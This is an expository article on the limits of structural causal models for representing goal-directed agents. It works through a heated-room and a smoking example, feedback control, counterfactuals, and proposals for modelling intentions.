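# Why standard structural causal models cannot represent agents whose actions depend on their own goals

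## Structural causal models and the example of a heated room

A structural causal model describes mathematically how the quantities in a system affect one another, using variables and equations that compute each variable from its direct causes. Researchers use it to work out what they should observe in the system, what will happen if they intervene, and what would have happened under different conditions. The idea goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright, who drew diagrams of causal paths in the 1920s. Econometricians, electrical engineers and social scientists developed similar models, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the framework the form most people now know.

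Standard structural causal models have difficulty representing someone who acts on purpose. A person turns on a heater because the room would otherwise be cold, so the reason for the action is among its effects, but the arrows in a causal model run only from cause to effect. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) works through this difficulty with two small examples, a heated room and a smoker.

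### The parts of a model

A structural causal model has four parts. The endogenous variables X_1, …, X_N are the quantities that the modeller wants to explain. The exogenous variables U_1, …, U_N are random inputs, one for each endogenous variable, and they stand for all the causes that the model leaves out. Each endogenous variable has a function, and each exogenous variable has a probability distribution. The function computes the variable from its direct causes and its random input:

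X_i = f_i(direct causes of X_i, U_i)

In the heated room there are three endogenous variables: the weather W (1 for mild, 0 for bad), the heater H (1 for on, 0 for off) and the room temperature T. For their simulations Compagno and Zennaro use these equations:

- W = U_W
- H = U_H
- T = W + H + U_T

Here U_W and U_H are fair coin flips, and U_T is normal noise with a variance of 10⁻²⁰, included only so that statistical tests can run. A temperature near 0 means a cold room, and a temperature near 1 means a comfortable one. In the first description of the example, all three variables are binary, but under the equations T can also reach about 2, when the heater is on in mild weather. The heater goes on and off by its own coin flip, regardless of the weather or the temperature. The model is therefore an agentless model, which is a causal model of the system as it runs when nobody acts on it for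 a purpose.

Every such model has a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function uses it. The graph usually omits the random inputs. For the room, the graph is W → T ← H. It contains less information than the equations, because it shows that the heater affects the temperature but not whether it raises or lowers it, or by how much. An arrow from X to Y means, roughly, that with the other variables held fixed at some values, changing X from outside would still change Y. A variable's parents are its direct causes. Its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forward and, by convention, the variable itself.

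Modellers usually add two assumptions. The first is that the graph has no loops, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Such a graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Without loops, one can always solve the equations by computing the variables in order from causes to effects. With loops, the equations can have many solutions or none. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a model of two variables. The equations X_1 = X_2 and X_2 = X_1 hold whenever the two variables are equal, so any number is a solution, while X_1 = X_2 + 1 and X_2 = X_1 have no solution. Some models with loops avoid both problems, but the modeller has to prove this case by case.

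The other assumption is that the random inputs are independent of one another. It fails when an unmeasured factor, or hidden common cause, influences two of the variables. Suppose a gene both inclined people to smoke and weakened their lungs. In a model that included smoking and lung damage but not the gene, the inputs of the two variables would be correlated, and the modeller would have to record this, usually with a double-headed arrow between the variables. An acyclic model is called Markovian if its inputs are independent and semi-Markovian if they are allowed to be dependent. Compagno and Zennaro assume throughout that their agentless models are Markovian.

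### What the graph implies about data

Two variables are independent if knowing the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged, or equivalently if Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B) for all their values. They are independent given a third variable if this holds among cases that share the same value of the third variable. The independences to expect depend on how the arrows meet, and there are only three patterns for three variables in a row.

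In a chain, X → Y → Z, X influences Z only through Y. If the room has a thermometer, the heater affects the temperature and the temperature affects the reading. The heater's state and the reading are dependent, but someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing more about the reading from the state of the heater.

In a fork, X ← Y → Z, Y is a common cause of X and Z. For example, smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, so the two are correlated in the population, but they are independent among smokers alone or non-smokers alone.

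The collider, X → Y ← Z, behaves the opposite way: X and Z are independent, but selecting on their common effect Y can make them dependent. In the heated room, weather and heater are two independent coin flips, so their four combinations are equally common. If we keep only the records in which T is close to 1, two combinations remain: bad weather with the heater on, and mild weather with the heater off. Within these records, the state of the heater can be inferred exactly from the weather, although neither influences the other and nothing influences both.

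The general rule, known as d-separation, combines these patterns. It applies to two variables and a set of other variables whose values are known. A path between the two variables, whatever the direction of its arrows, is blocked if it contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is known, or if it contains a collider and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is known. If every path between the two variables is blocked, the known set separates them.

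The Markov condition is the requirement that variables which the graph separates in this sense are independent in the data. For a DAG, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives two further formulations that come to the same thing. Given its parents, a variable is independent of everything except its own descendants. And the joint probability of all the variables is the product of the probability of each given its parents, which for the heated room means

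Pr(W, H, T) = Pr(W) × Pr(H) × Pr(T | W, H).

The separate factors Pr(W) and Pr(H) amount to the claim that weather and heater are independent.

Pearl and his co-author Thomas Verma proved that an acyclic model with independent inputs must satisfy the Markov condition. A dependence that the graph rules out therefore shows that at least one of the modeller's assumptions is false, but not which one. There may be a missing arrow or a hidden common cause, or the variables may be badly chosen. For example, if X, Y and Z are unrelated quantities and one measures X + Y and Y + Z, the two sums are dependent although neither causes the other. Similarly, if a common cause comes in many degrees but the data record it only as high or low, fixing the recorded value does not remove all the dependence between its effects. This problem could arise when applying the heater example to real houses, because "mild"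 and "bad" are coarse measurements of the weather.

Faithfulness is the converse requirement that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. It can fail when influences cancel. For example, a heater might be wired to an outdoor sensor that switches it on in bad weather and off in mild weather. The weather then affects the temperature both directly and through the heater, and with the equation above the two effects cancel exactly. The temperature stays at 1, so weather and temperature look unrelated even though the weather affects the temperature. *Graphical Causal Models* describes such a case as requiring "an elaborate conspiracy" among the distributions, which almost any change in them would destroy. Similarly, a theorem for linear models shows that the parameter values producing exact cancellation form a set of measure zero. These results give reason to expect faithfulness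 when nobody has tuned the parameters, but much less reason to expect it in regulated systems, which are designed to cancel disturbances.

Even when both conditions hold, independences seldom determine a single graph. The chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z, and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply the same independences, so a modeller cannot distinguish them by passively observing which variables are independent. The collider X → Y ← Z implies different independences, so the modeller can identify it from data alone if there are no hidden common causes.

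### Setting a variable and changing a rule

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside the model. In the equations, the constant x replaces the function that normally determines X, and the other equations stay the same. In the graph, the arrows into X disappear.

Setting X to x differs from observing that X has the value x. If someone finds the room cold, with T near 0, then under the equations above the weather must be bad and the heater off. But if a burst of cold air from a broken window forces T to 0, we learn nothing about either coin flip, because the temperature no longer depends on its usual causes.

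The probability of an outcome given an observed action can differ greatly from its probability when the action is set by intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Cheryl, who on one day in five has a potassium deficiency that she cannot notice. The deficiency raises the probability that she eats a banana from 0.1 to 0.9, and it does the same to the probability that she gets a migraine. The banana itself is harmless. On days when she is observed to eat one, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65. If she eats one by intervention, do(banana), it is 0.26, the same as if she abstains by intervention, because her choice no longer depends on the deficiency.

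The example also shows that causal modellers usually represent a person's action as an intervention, which involves a strong idealisation. The philosopher James Woodward proposes that nothing else the model describes should influence whatever carries out an intervention. The standard case is a randomised trial in which a coin flip decides who gets the drug. Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, likewise reads "if it were A" as A being "forced to be true by some unspecified action that is exogenous" to the relationships under study. On this approach, the model includes the effects of an action but not its causes.

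A mechanism change, do(X = g), is more general than an ordinary intervention because the modeller replaces the function for X with a new function g, which need not be a constant. If the owner insulates the walls so that the weather counts for half as much, the equation for temperature becomes T = 0.5W + H + U_T. This changes how the temperature is determined without fixing its value. Compagno and Zennaro call a mechanism change well-behaved if the new function uses the same inputs as the old one or fewer, so the graph can lose arrows but not gain any. An ordinary intervention is the extreme case in which g has no inputs.

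### Counterfactuals and the twin graph

A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in an observed case if something had been different. Suppose the weather was bad (W = 0), the heater was on (H = 1) and the room was comfortable (T = 1). Would the room have been comfortable with the heater off? Pearl's procedure for answering this has three steps.

1. Abduction: use the observations to work out the random inputs. Here U_W = 0, U_H = 1 and U_T = 0.
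2. Action: perform the intervention, replacing the heater's equation with H = 0.
3. Prediction: solve the changed equations with the inputs from the first step. This gives T = 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.

So the room would have been cold. In general, the observations do not determine the inputs exactly, so the first step gives an updated probability distribution over them instead of single values.

The order of observing and intervening matters. When a researcher studies an intervention, the observations come from the world in which the intervention took place. For a counterfactual, they come from the world in which it did not, and the researcher uses what they show about the random inputs to work out what would have happened with the intervention.

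Counterfactuals also require more knowledge than interventions do. In another example from the encyclopedia, 11 per cent of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer, compared with 6 per cent of otherwise similar people who were not exposed. Ted was exposed and developed lung cancer. These figures don't determine the probability that he would have stayed healthy without the asbestos. If 6 per cent of people get cancer regardless of exposure and another 5 per cent get it only if exposed, the probability is 5/11, or about 0.45. If nobody gets it regardless, 11 per cent get it only if exposed, and a different 6 per cent get it only if *not* exposed, the probability is 1. The second case would be biologically strange, but it fits the same figures. Without more information about the functions and their random inputs, we can say only that the probability is between 5/11 and 1. Any account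 of agents that relies on what would have happened without their action needs such information too.

In 1994, Pearl and Alexander Balke introduced a second way to compute a counterfactual, which represents the actual and imagined worlds in a single graph. The method copies every endogenous variable, so W, H and T gain counterparts W′, H′ and T′ with the same functions. It does not copy the random inputs, so U_W feeds both W and W′, U_H feeds both H and H′, and U_T feeds both T and T′. The intervention applies only to the copies, removing the arrow from U_H to H′ and setting H′ to 0. In the resulting twin graph, the actual and imagined rooms differ only in the heater and its effects.

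Both rooms share their inputs, so learning something about the actual room changes the probabilities for the imagined one, and an ordinary calculation on the doubled graph replaces a separate abduction step. Avoiding that step was the original attraction, because it can take a great deal of computing, as *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) explains. According to *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025), the answers agree with those of the three-step procedure whenever the equations have a unique solution, which acyclic models always have. Bongers and colleagues add that twinning an acyclic model never creates a loop. Compagno and Zennaro's proposal, the structural final model, is a variant of this construction.

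### A warm room and a smoker

Now suppose that a researcher who accepts the graph W → T ← H collects data from the house and finds this:

| Weather (W) | Temperature (T) | Heater (H) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The room is comfortable in every row of the data, and the heater is on exactly when the weather is bad. We would not expect this pattern if the weather and the heater were independent coin flips. Compagno and Zennaro ask whether an agent operating the heater produced the data.

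Their other example is a fork. Smoking S causes pleasure P and also lung damage D, in the form of tar deposits. In the version they simulate, the equations for the two effects are

- D = 0.3S + U_D
- P = 0.5S + 1 + U_P

with standard normal noise in each, and smoking itself is a coin flip as long as no agent is at work. This time there is no doubt that somebody is acting: an agent smokes, and experiences both the pleasure and the damage. What Compagno and Zennaro want to know is whether the agent smokes *in order to* get lung damage. Almost anybody would answer no. But the two equations have the same form, and each effect follows from smoking in the same way. Observed independences are of little help either, since the fork P ← S → D implies the same ones as the chain P → S → D, in which pleasure would be a cause of smoking.

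Compagno and Zennaro set two minimal requirements for an agent. Its behaviour must depend on the state of some variables in the model (state-awareness), and it must aim at a state that the model can express (goal-directedness). They explain goal-directedness by saying that the agent maximises the probability of some configuration of the variables. Elsewhere in the paper, they allow agents whose rule of action is biased or far from optimal. This does not fit perfectly with maximisation, but it is closer to how they use the word "agent". They do not require the agent to be rational or moral, and neither condition refers to a mind. A thermostat responds to the temperature and holds it near a set point, so on a literal reading it would seem to qualify.

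In each example, the agent sets one variable, the policy variable, in order to influence another, the goal variable. In the room, the policy variable is the heater and the goal variable is the temperature. The agent's policy is the rule that connects them, such as "switch the heater on if the room would otherwise be cold". For the smoker, the policy variable is smoking, and the researcher would like to find out what the goal variable is. In both cases, the policy variable is a cause of the goal variable, but the agent also sets the policy variable with the goal variable in mind. How can a model whose arrows run only from causes to effects represent this?

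## What a causal model without the agent fails to explain

### A dependence that the graph rules out

The weather is bad in three of the researcher's four rows, and the heater is on in three. If weather and heater were independent, as the graph W → T ← H implies, bad weather and a running heater would coincide in about 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of the rows, but they coincide in 3/4. Mild weather with the heater on would make up about another 3/16 of the rows, but it never occurs.

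Four rows could be luck, because under the coin-flip equations the heater is in the opposite state to the weather half the time, so four such rows in succession have a probability of 1/16. But if the pattern continues for a thousand rows, the modeller can't reproduce it by making bad weather more common, running the heater more often or weakening its effect on the temperature. Weather and heater stay independent after any of these changes, because their independence follows from the graph and the independent random inputs alone.

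A harmless explanation would be that somebody kept only the records of comfortable days. Temperature is a collider, so this selection would make weather and heater dependent in just this way. The researcher can rule this out by checking that the log covers every day. If it does, the uncomfortable days never happened, although the equations predict them half of the time. *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) argues that people who keep their rooms warm in summer and winter are themselves controlling for a collider, and so create a dependence between the season and the heater. Because they prevent uncomfortable days, the data look the same as if someone had deleted those days from the records.

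### How regulation hides a cause

The table also shows the same temperature whether the heater is on or off, even though the heater warms the room. From the data alone, neither the heater nor the weather appears to affect the temperature.

Analyzing both causes together does not reveal their effects either. Suppose the researcher fits the equation T = a + bW + cH. Since H = 1 − W in every row, the right-hand side equals a + c + (b − c)W, which is 1 whatever the weather if b = c and a = 1 − c. The true values, a = 0 and b = c = 1, meet these conditions, but so do a = 1 and b = c = 0, which would mean that neither the weather nor the heater has any effect.

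Economists know this problem as "Milton Friedman's thermostat". A post on the blog Worthwhile Canadian Initiative, quoted in The American Prospect, explains it with a driver who keeps a constant speed on a hilly road. A passenger who knew nothing about cars would see the pedal move and the slope change while the speed stayed the same, and might conclude that neither affects the speed. Watching an unskilled driver would not help, because the variations in speed would then reflect the driver's errors. If the driver underestimates the hills, the car slows down whenever the pedal goes down, so the correlation between pedal and speed has the wrong sign.

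The name comes from *The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003), a newspaper article about the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Friedman compared inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a changeable climate, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a fairly good thermostat. To keep prices stable, the central bank has to offset changes in output and in velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. While velocity was rising, from 1988 to 1997, the Fed held money growth to 3.2 per cent a year. When velocity fell again, it let money grow by 7.5 per cent a year. Inflation stayed low and fairly stable throughout, so anyone comparing only money growth and inflation would think that more than doubling money growth had little effect on inflation. Friedman's explanation is that the extra money offset the fall in velocity. The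 stable years alone cannot confirm this, because they would look much the same if money had no effect on prices and something else kept inflation steady.

Rodríguez and Rowe (2002), in *Why U.S. Money does not Cause U.S. Output*, conclude that standard statistical tests of whether money causes output are meaningless if the central bank chooses its policy to smooth output. In an earlier version of the paper (2001), they propose looking at a place that the policy affects but is not meant to stabilize. Hong Kong fixes its currency to the dollar, so its monetary policy is made in Washington without regard to Hong Kong's output, and the effect of US money should show up there. The equivalent in the heated house would be a cellar on the same heating circuit whose temperature nobody tries to control.

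Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, studied the effect in simulated control systems, which are devices that actively hold some quantity at a set value. In his simplest example, the controller has an output O (in a house, the heat it supplies), a sensed quantity P (the temperature) and a target R. A disturbance D stands for everything else that influences P. The system obeys two equations:

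- rate of change of O = k(R − P)
- P = O + D

The output rises while the temperature is below the target, falls while it is above, and stops changing only when they are equal, at O = R − D. Kennaway set the target to 0 and k to 100, let the disturbance vary slowly compared with the controller's response, and ran the simulation for a million time steps. The temperature had a correlation of 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance, neither of which is distinguishable from zero in a run of this kind. The output and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, although they are connected only through the temperature.

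The heated room is a simpler example of the same pattern. A discovery method that assumes faithfulness would connect the weather with the heater and connect the temperature to neither, getting all three pairs wrong. Kennaway points out that the data from his control systems are always faithful to some causal graph, but never to the true one.

This is a more serious problem for faithfulness than an accidental cancellation, which almost any change in the parameters would destroy. In Kennaway's system, the output would still settle at R − D if k were halved or doubled, because the feedback cancels the disturbance whatever its value. His result does not contradict the theorems about acyclic models, since output and temperature influence each other in a loop. When the disturbances change much faster than the controller can respond, different correlations appear, though output and temperature remain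 uncorrelated.

Measuring most of the disturbances is not enough either. In a further simulation, Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured. The temperature was still exactly the sum of the output and all disturbances, but its correlation with the sum of the output and the *measured* disturbances was only 0.132. This correlation weakens as regulation improves, because a well-regulated temperature hardly varies and a small unmeasured influence is enough to obscure everything else.

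### What the standard operators can do

If the modeller keeps the graph unchanged and represents the person's action as an intervention, the model sets the heater to a value but leaves out the person's rule for when to set it. With do(H = 1), the temperature becomes W + 1, so the room is comfortable in bad weather and too hot in mild weather. With do(H = 0), the temperature becomes W, so the room is cold whenever the weather is bad. Choosing between the two interventions by another coin flip leaves the heater independent of the weather.

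A mechanism change, do(H = g(T)), can express a rule such as switching the heater on if T is below 0.5 and off otherwise. But T is an effect of H, so the new function creates a loop, and in bad weather no value of T satisfies the equations, because a cold room would turn on the heater that makes it warm. The loop arises because the rule uses the wrong temperature. T is the room's actual temperature, including the heater's contribution, and in the data it is always close to 1, so a rule based on T could never determine when to turn the heater on. The person's decision depends on the temperature the room would have without the heater, and no variable in the model represents that temperature.

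A modeller can keep the graph free of loops by letting the new function depend only on variables that are not effects of the heater. Definitions of policies often include such a restriction. For instance, Compagno and Zennaro define a dynamic treatment, for models with time steps, as a rule of action that can depend only on variables from earlier steps. In the model of the heated room, which has no time steps, the weather is the only measured variable the heater can still respond to. The policy do(H = 1 − W) creates no loop and reproduces the table exactly.

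### An arrow from the weather to the heater

If that policy works, the researcher could just as well write it into the model by adding an arrow from W to H and the function H = 1 − W. Compagno and Zennaro treat this as one of two possible responses to the data. The researcher can conclude that the graph lacked an arrow or, if there are good grounds for trusting the graph and the independence of the inputs, take the dependence as a sign that an agent is present.

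The extended model fits the data, but this is weak evidence for the arrow W → H. The arrows W → H, W → T and H → T connect every pair of variables, so the graph implies no independences, and no data on these three variables can violate the Markov condition. The arrow W → H would certainly be right for a heater wired to an outdoor sensor, which would produce the same table. The fit therefore doesn't show whether the arrow is also right for a person.

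Compagno and Zennaro argue that someone who expects to feel cold will turn on the heater even if the sun is shining, and looks out of the window only to estimate how warm the room will be. In their view, the action depends only on the goal, and the weather just informs the estimate. To some extent, whether the weather influences the heater is a choice of description. If we could intervene on the weather, the heater's state would change too, so in that sense the weather does influence it. But the two descriptions lead to different predictions when something other than the weather also affects the temperature.

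Suppose the room has a wood stove. Let Q be 1 when the stove is lit and 0 otherwise, and let T = W + H + Q, ignoring the tiny noise term. In the model with the added arrow, the heater still follows H = 1 − W. But the person turns on the heater only if the room would be cold with it off (W + Q < 0.5).

| Weather (W) | Stove (Q) | Temperature with heater off | Added arrow: H and T | Person: H and T |
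|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |

The predictions differ only when the weather is bad and the stove is lit. The outdoor sensor then overheats the room, while the person leaves the heater off. As long as nobody lights the stove, no amount of data on W, H and T can distinguish the sensor from the person.

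The modeller can repair the model again by adding an arrow from Q to H, with H = (1 − W)(1 − Q). But guests and sunlight also warm the room, and every cause of the temperature that is not an effect of the heater needs its own arrow to H. With n such causes, each present or absent, the heater's function has to cover 2ⁿ combinations. The person's rule remains "turn on the heater if the room would otherwise be cold", however many causes there are.

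Kennaway describes the same property in a room thermostat. A candle placed near the thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat warms up and reduces the furnace's output. The thermostat senses only its own temperature, so it cannot distinguish a candle from a crowd of people or warm weather. An arrow from candle to furnace would record a real dependence, but it would also suggest a separate mechanism by which the furnace detects candles, and none exists. Kennaway adds that a controller that did measure disturbances and compute its output from them would leave every unmeasured disturbance unopposed. The comparison with a person is not exact, since a thermostat responds only after the temperature changes, whereas a person can estimate the temperature in advance. In both cases, though, the response depends on the regulated quantity, measured or estimated, rather than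 on a list of its causes.

### Intended and unintended effects

The smoking example raises a different difficulty, because here the data can be consistent with the graph. Suppose the agent smokes for pleasure. Lung damage still depends only on smoking and its own noise, so the independence implied by the fork P ← S → D still holds. The researcher sees no violation of the Markov condition but still cannot tell what purpose the smoking serves.

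An action produces all of its effects together, but the agent intends only some of them. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) calls this the "fundamental problem" of teleological inference, meaning inference about the ends of actions. Someone who puts a coin into a coffee machine gets a coffee, has one coin less and uses up some water and electricity. A complete causal model of the machine would represent all these effects in the same way.

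Larger models allow more kinds of mistake about an agent's goal. In another of Compagno's examples, practising sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which makes them live longer. Sport also wins them medals. Suppose a researcher believes that people practise sport to get fit. Those people might instead want a later effect, a longer life, with fitness only a means to it. They might want to lose weight, an intermediate step, and get fit as a by-product. Or they might want medals, which lie on a separate branch of the graph. All four hypotheses are compatible with the same arrows, and knowing the strength of every effect would not show which one is true.

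Compagno makes the difficulty more precise with two pairs of counterfactuals about smoking. If a smoker quit, the pleasure would stop, and so would the damage to the lungs. Both statements follow from the causal model, which treats pleasure and damage alike as effects of smoking. The second pair concerns how changing these effects would change the action. If cigarettes no longer gave pleasure, the smoker would quit, but if they no longer caused damage, the same person would go on smoking. This difference is what we mean when we say that the person smokes for pleasure.

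A standard structural causal model does have an answer to the second pair of questions, and for this smoker half of it is wrong. Setting an effect from outside never changes its cause, so in the model

Pr(S | do(P = 0)) = Pr(S | do(D = 0)) = Pr(S).

The model predicts that people will smoke as much as before if smoking no longer gives them pleasure. It makes the same prediction if smoking no longer causes damage, and in that case it happens to be right.

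Compagno concludes from such cases that purposes lie outside causal models altogether, and the earlier paper *Final models* (2023) states that "Teleological questions cannot be asked within a causal model." Part of the argument is that an intervention, do(X), is an operation on a model and so cannot also be a variable in it. This part seems too strong, because a modeller can always add an ordinary variable that switches X between following its usual function and taking a value imposed from outside. The argument is stronger when it concerns the reason for setting X. The switch indicates only *that* someone has set X, and the model still has no way to mark one of the effects of X as the one that X was set to bring about.

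### Seven requirements for a model of agents

Compagno and Zennaro turn these difficulties into a list of seven requirements:

1. Causal grounding: an operator should turn the agentless model into a model with the agent, so that researchers can test the agentless model on its own and apply it to agents with different policy variables and goals.
2. State-awareness: the model should make explicit which state the agent responds to.
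3. Goal-directedness: the model should make explicit which state the agent is trying to bring about.
4. Explaining data: data that violate the Markov condition in the agentless model should satisfy it in the model with the agent.
5. Discriminating intentions: the model should help researchers use data to find out which of several possible goals the agent has.
6. No loops: the model with the agent should still have an acyclic graph.
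7. No time: the model should work for data without time steps, in which each row is an independent draw from the same distribution.

The requirements to explain data and to discriminate intentions come from the heater and smoker examples, and a proposal that met neither would not have addressed the problem. Explaining data is easy, since an arrow from weather to heater gives a graph that implies no independences the data could violate. State-awareness and goal-directedness follow from what Compagno and Zennaro mean by an agent. They also require both to be *explicit*, which is a stronger demand because a model might reproduce an agent's behaviour without showing the reasons for it, and such a model could be enough for someone who only wants to predict the heating bill.

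There is a good practical case for causal grounding. If the occupants go on holiday, the heater and the weather become independent again, although the physics of the room has not changed. New occupants might run the heater for a different reason. It is therefore useful to describe the room once and the people separately, but a model with the arrow W → H combines the two. However, testing the agentless model on its own requires either observations made while nobody was acting or reliable knowledge of how the system works. If somebody has always lived in the house, researchers may have to rely entirely on that knowledge.

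The exclusion of loops is more a matter of choice, since some models with loops also have unique solutions. Compagno and Zennaro defend the exclusion partly on the ground that causes precede their effects. That is a reason to exclude an effect that changes its own earlier cause, but not feedback of the kind found in Kennaway's controller, where the output changes the temperature and the temperature then changes the later output. Such a loop looks like backward causation only if the model leaves out time, as it must under the seventh requirement. That requirement is reasonable for a researcher who has only a table of unordered days, but nothing about agents makes it necessary.

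These choices matter because Compagno and Zennaro use the list to compare their proposal with earlier ones, and only theirs meets all seven requirements. By their reckoning, putting the agent's intention into an endogenous variable fails causal grounding and creates a loop, but meets the other five requirements. Models with time steps fail causal grounding and the requirement to avoid using time. Putting the agent into the random inputs fails the first five requirements. Someone who dropped causal grounding and accepted either loops or time steps would therefore have no reason, on this list, to look for a new operator.

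### When "cannot" is true

A causal model without the agent cannot reproduce the table of weather, temperature and heater if its graph has no arrows into W or H, its inputs are independent and the set of records is complete. This is simple to prove. W is then a function of U_W alone and H is a function of U_H alone, so W and H are independent, and H = 1 − W can hold in every row only if neither variable ever changes. A modeller who drops any one of these assumptions can reproduce the table by adding an arrow from W to H, a hidden common cause of the two variables, or a filter on the records.

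An acyclic model can also reproduce what the person would do in other circumstances, though this takes more work. With the heater off, the temperature is W + Q + U_T, and the heater affects none of these quantities. The modeller can therefore use the rule "H = 1 if W + Q + U_T < 0.5, and H = 0 otherwise" without creating a loop. The same substitution works for any agent who responds to the value that the goal variable would have if the policy variable were fixed at some default, provided the modeller knows the relevant equations. The substitution has two drawbacks. First, U_T now influences both the heater and the temperature, so the modeller must either include it as an endogenous variable or give up the independence of the inputs. Second, the heater's function now contains a copy of the temperature's equation. If the owner seals the windows so well that the room is warm in any weather,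 the equation for T changes but the copy does not, so in the model the heater still comes on whenever the weather is bad and the stove is unlit. To avoid this, the modeller must either rewrite the heater's function by hand or have anticipated the change by including the windows as a variable.

A standard structural causal model can describe what an agent does without representing the agent's goal. Suppose damp laundry hangs in the room and dries exactly when the room is warm. One person heats the room for comfort and another to dry the laundry, and they turn on the heater on exactly the same days. The same function describes both, and none of the model's four parts distinguishes them. This limit follows from the definition of a structural causal model, whatever the graph, so the modeller has to add something to the model to represent the goal. If the owner buys a tumble dryer, the second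 person may stop heating the room while the first continues. A standard model that includes the dryer can represent this difference with two different functions for the heater, but it still does not represent either person's goal.

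## Treating the agent as outside noise

The random inputs of a structural causal model stand for everything the graph leaves out, so a modeller can include the person in them without changing the graph. In the agentless model of the room, the heater follows H = U_H, and whoever works the switch is part of U_H. The modeller then only has to choose a distribution for U_H, and perhaps drop the assumption that it is independent of the other inputs.

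### Matching how often the heater is on

Compagno and Zennaro begin with the simplest version. A researcher who knows that people heat their rooms in bad weather adjusts U_H until the heater is on as often as the weather is bad. In the four rows of data both frequencies are 0.75, so two weighted coins replace the two fair ones. They are still independent, which gives the following predictions:

| Weather | Heater | Room | Tuned model | Data |
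|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | on | comfortable | 56.25% | 75% |
| bad | off | cold | 18.75% | 0% |
| mild | off | comfortable | 6.25% | 25% |
| mild | on | overheated | 18.75% | 0% |

In the tuned model, bad weather and heating each occur as often as they do in the data, but the room is comfortable in only 62.5 per cent of cases rather than 100 per cent.

If the heater is on in a fraction h of cases, the room is comfortable in 0.75h + 0.25(1 − h) = 0.25 + 0.5h of them. This is highest, at 75 per cent, when the heater is always on, so matching the two frequencies gives less comfort than never turning the heater off. But with the heater always on, every mild day is too hot. No value of h can avoid this limit, because h sets only how often the heater runs, and the person's skill is in choosing when to run it.

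### A hidden common cause of weather and heater

The modeller can reproduce the joint distribution of all three variables by letting the inputs depend on each other. Let C be a coin that comes up 1 with probability 0.75, and let U_W = 1 − C and U_H = C. Now bad weather with the heater on makes up 75 per cent of cases, mild weather with the heater off makes up the other 25 per cent, and the temperature is always close to 1. The dependence adds a double-headed arrow between W and H to the graph, which makes the model semi-Markovian.

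Many researchers would suspect something like C as soon as they saw the table. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines assume that exogenous variables are independent. They call this partly a substantive claim, that causal connections produce statistical dependence, and partly a convention about representation. If exogenous variables turn out to be dependent, they conclude that the graph is incomplete, because either one of the variables causes another or the modeller has left out a common cause.

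The missing cause can simply be membership in a group. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines take an example from the statistician Udny Yule, in which half of all fathers and sons have some trait, but only a tenth of mothers and daughters do, and nobody inherits it. In the pooled records, 43 per cent of the children of parents with the trait have it too, compared with 30 per cent of children in general, because gender is a missing common cause. The heater table could arise in the same way, without anyone responding to anything, if one log combined a house in a mild valley where the heater is always off with a house on a cold mountain where it is always on.

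If there is only one house, C is harder to identify. It can't be the person, because C influences the weather and a person's heating habits don't. It could be the season if all the bad weather came in winter and the heater ran on a winter timer, in which case the model would be correct for that house.

An intervention on the weather distinguishes the timer from the person. An engineer could rebuild the room inside a climate chamber and make the weather mild every day, do(W = 1). The model leaves U_H unchanged, so the heater would still run on 75 per cent of days and overheat the room. With do(W = 0), the heater would stay off on 25 per cent of days and the room would be cold. The person would keep the room comfortable in both experiments.

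The same model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the heater. If the engineer jams the switch on, the home will be too hot on mild days, whoever lives there. The person no longer controls the heater, so it doesn't matter how the model represents them.

Allowing a hidden common cause also makes causal effects harder to estimate. Weather and heater are now connected through C, so a researcher can estimate the heater's effect only by comparing days with the same weather. The log contains no mild days with the heater on, so the researcher cannot make this comparison for mild days.

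The problem gets worse if the person responds to something that the log does not record. Suppose the weather is always bad, an unrecorded wood stove burns on half of the days, and the person uses the heater on the other half. The temperature is 1 whether or not the heater is on, so the heater appears to have no effect, although its true effect is 1. The stove is an unrecorded common cause of the heater's use and the temperature. A modeller who allows for such causes wherever somebody may be acting can no longer infer many effects that could otherwise be inferred from observational data.

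### Choices as interventions from outside

Much of the work on causal models deliberately leaves out the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* says that Pearl and others use "intervention" to mean a suitably exogenous causal process with no essential connection to human action. This suits researchers who want to predict an act's effects, because that requires knowing what was done but not why.

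Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, applied the idea to the theory of rational choice. They discuss Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one. The open box always holds a small sum. A predictor has put a million dollars into the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Evidential decision theorists recommend taking one box, because people who do so usually find the million, while causal decision theorists recommend taking both, because the choice can no longer change what the closed box contains. According to Meek and Glymour, much of this dispute depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about. Given that someone takes one box, the million is probably there, but given an *intervention*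 to take one box, the million is no more likely than before, because the intervention cuts the link between the choice and whatever the predictor relied on. Hitchcock (2016) extends this proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*.

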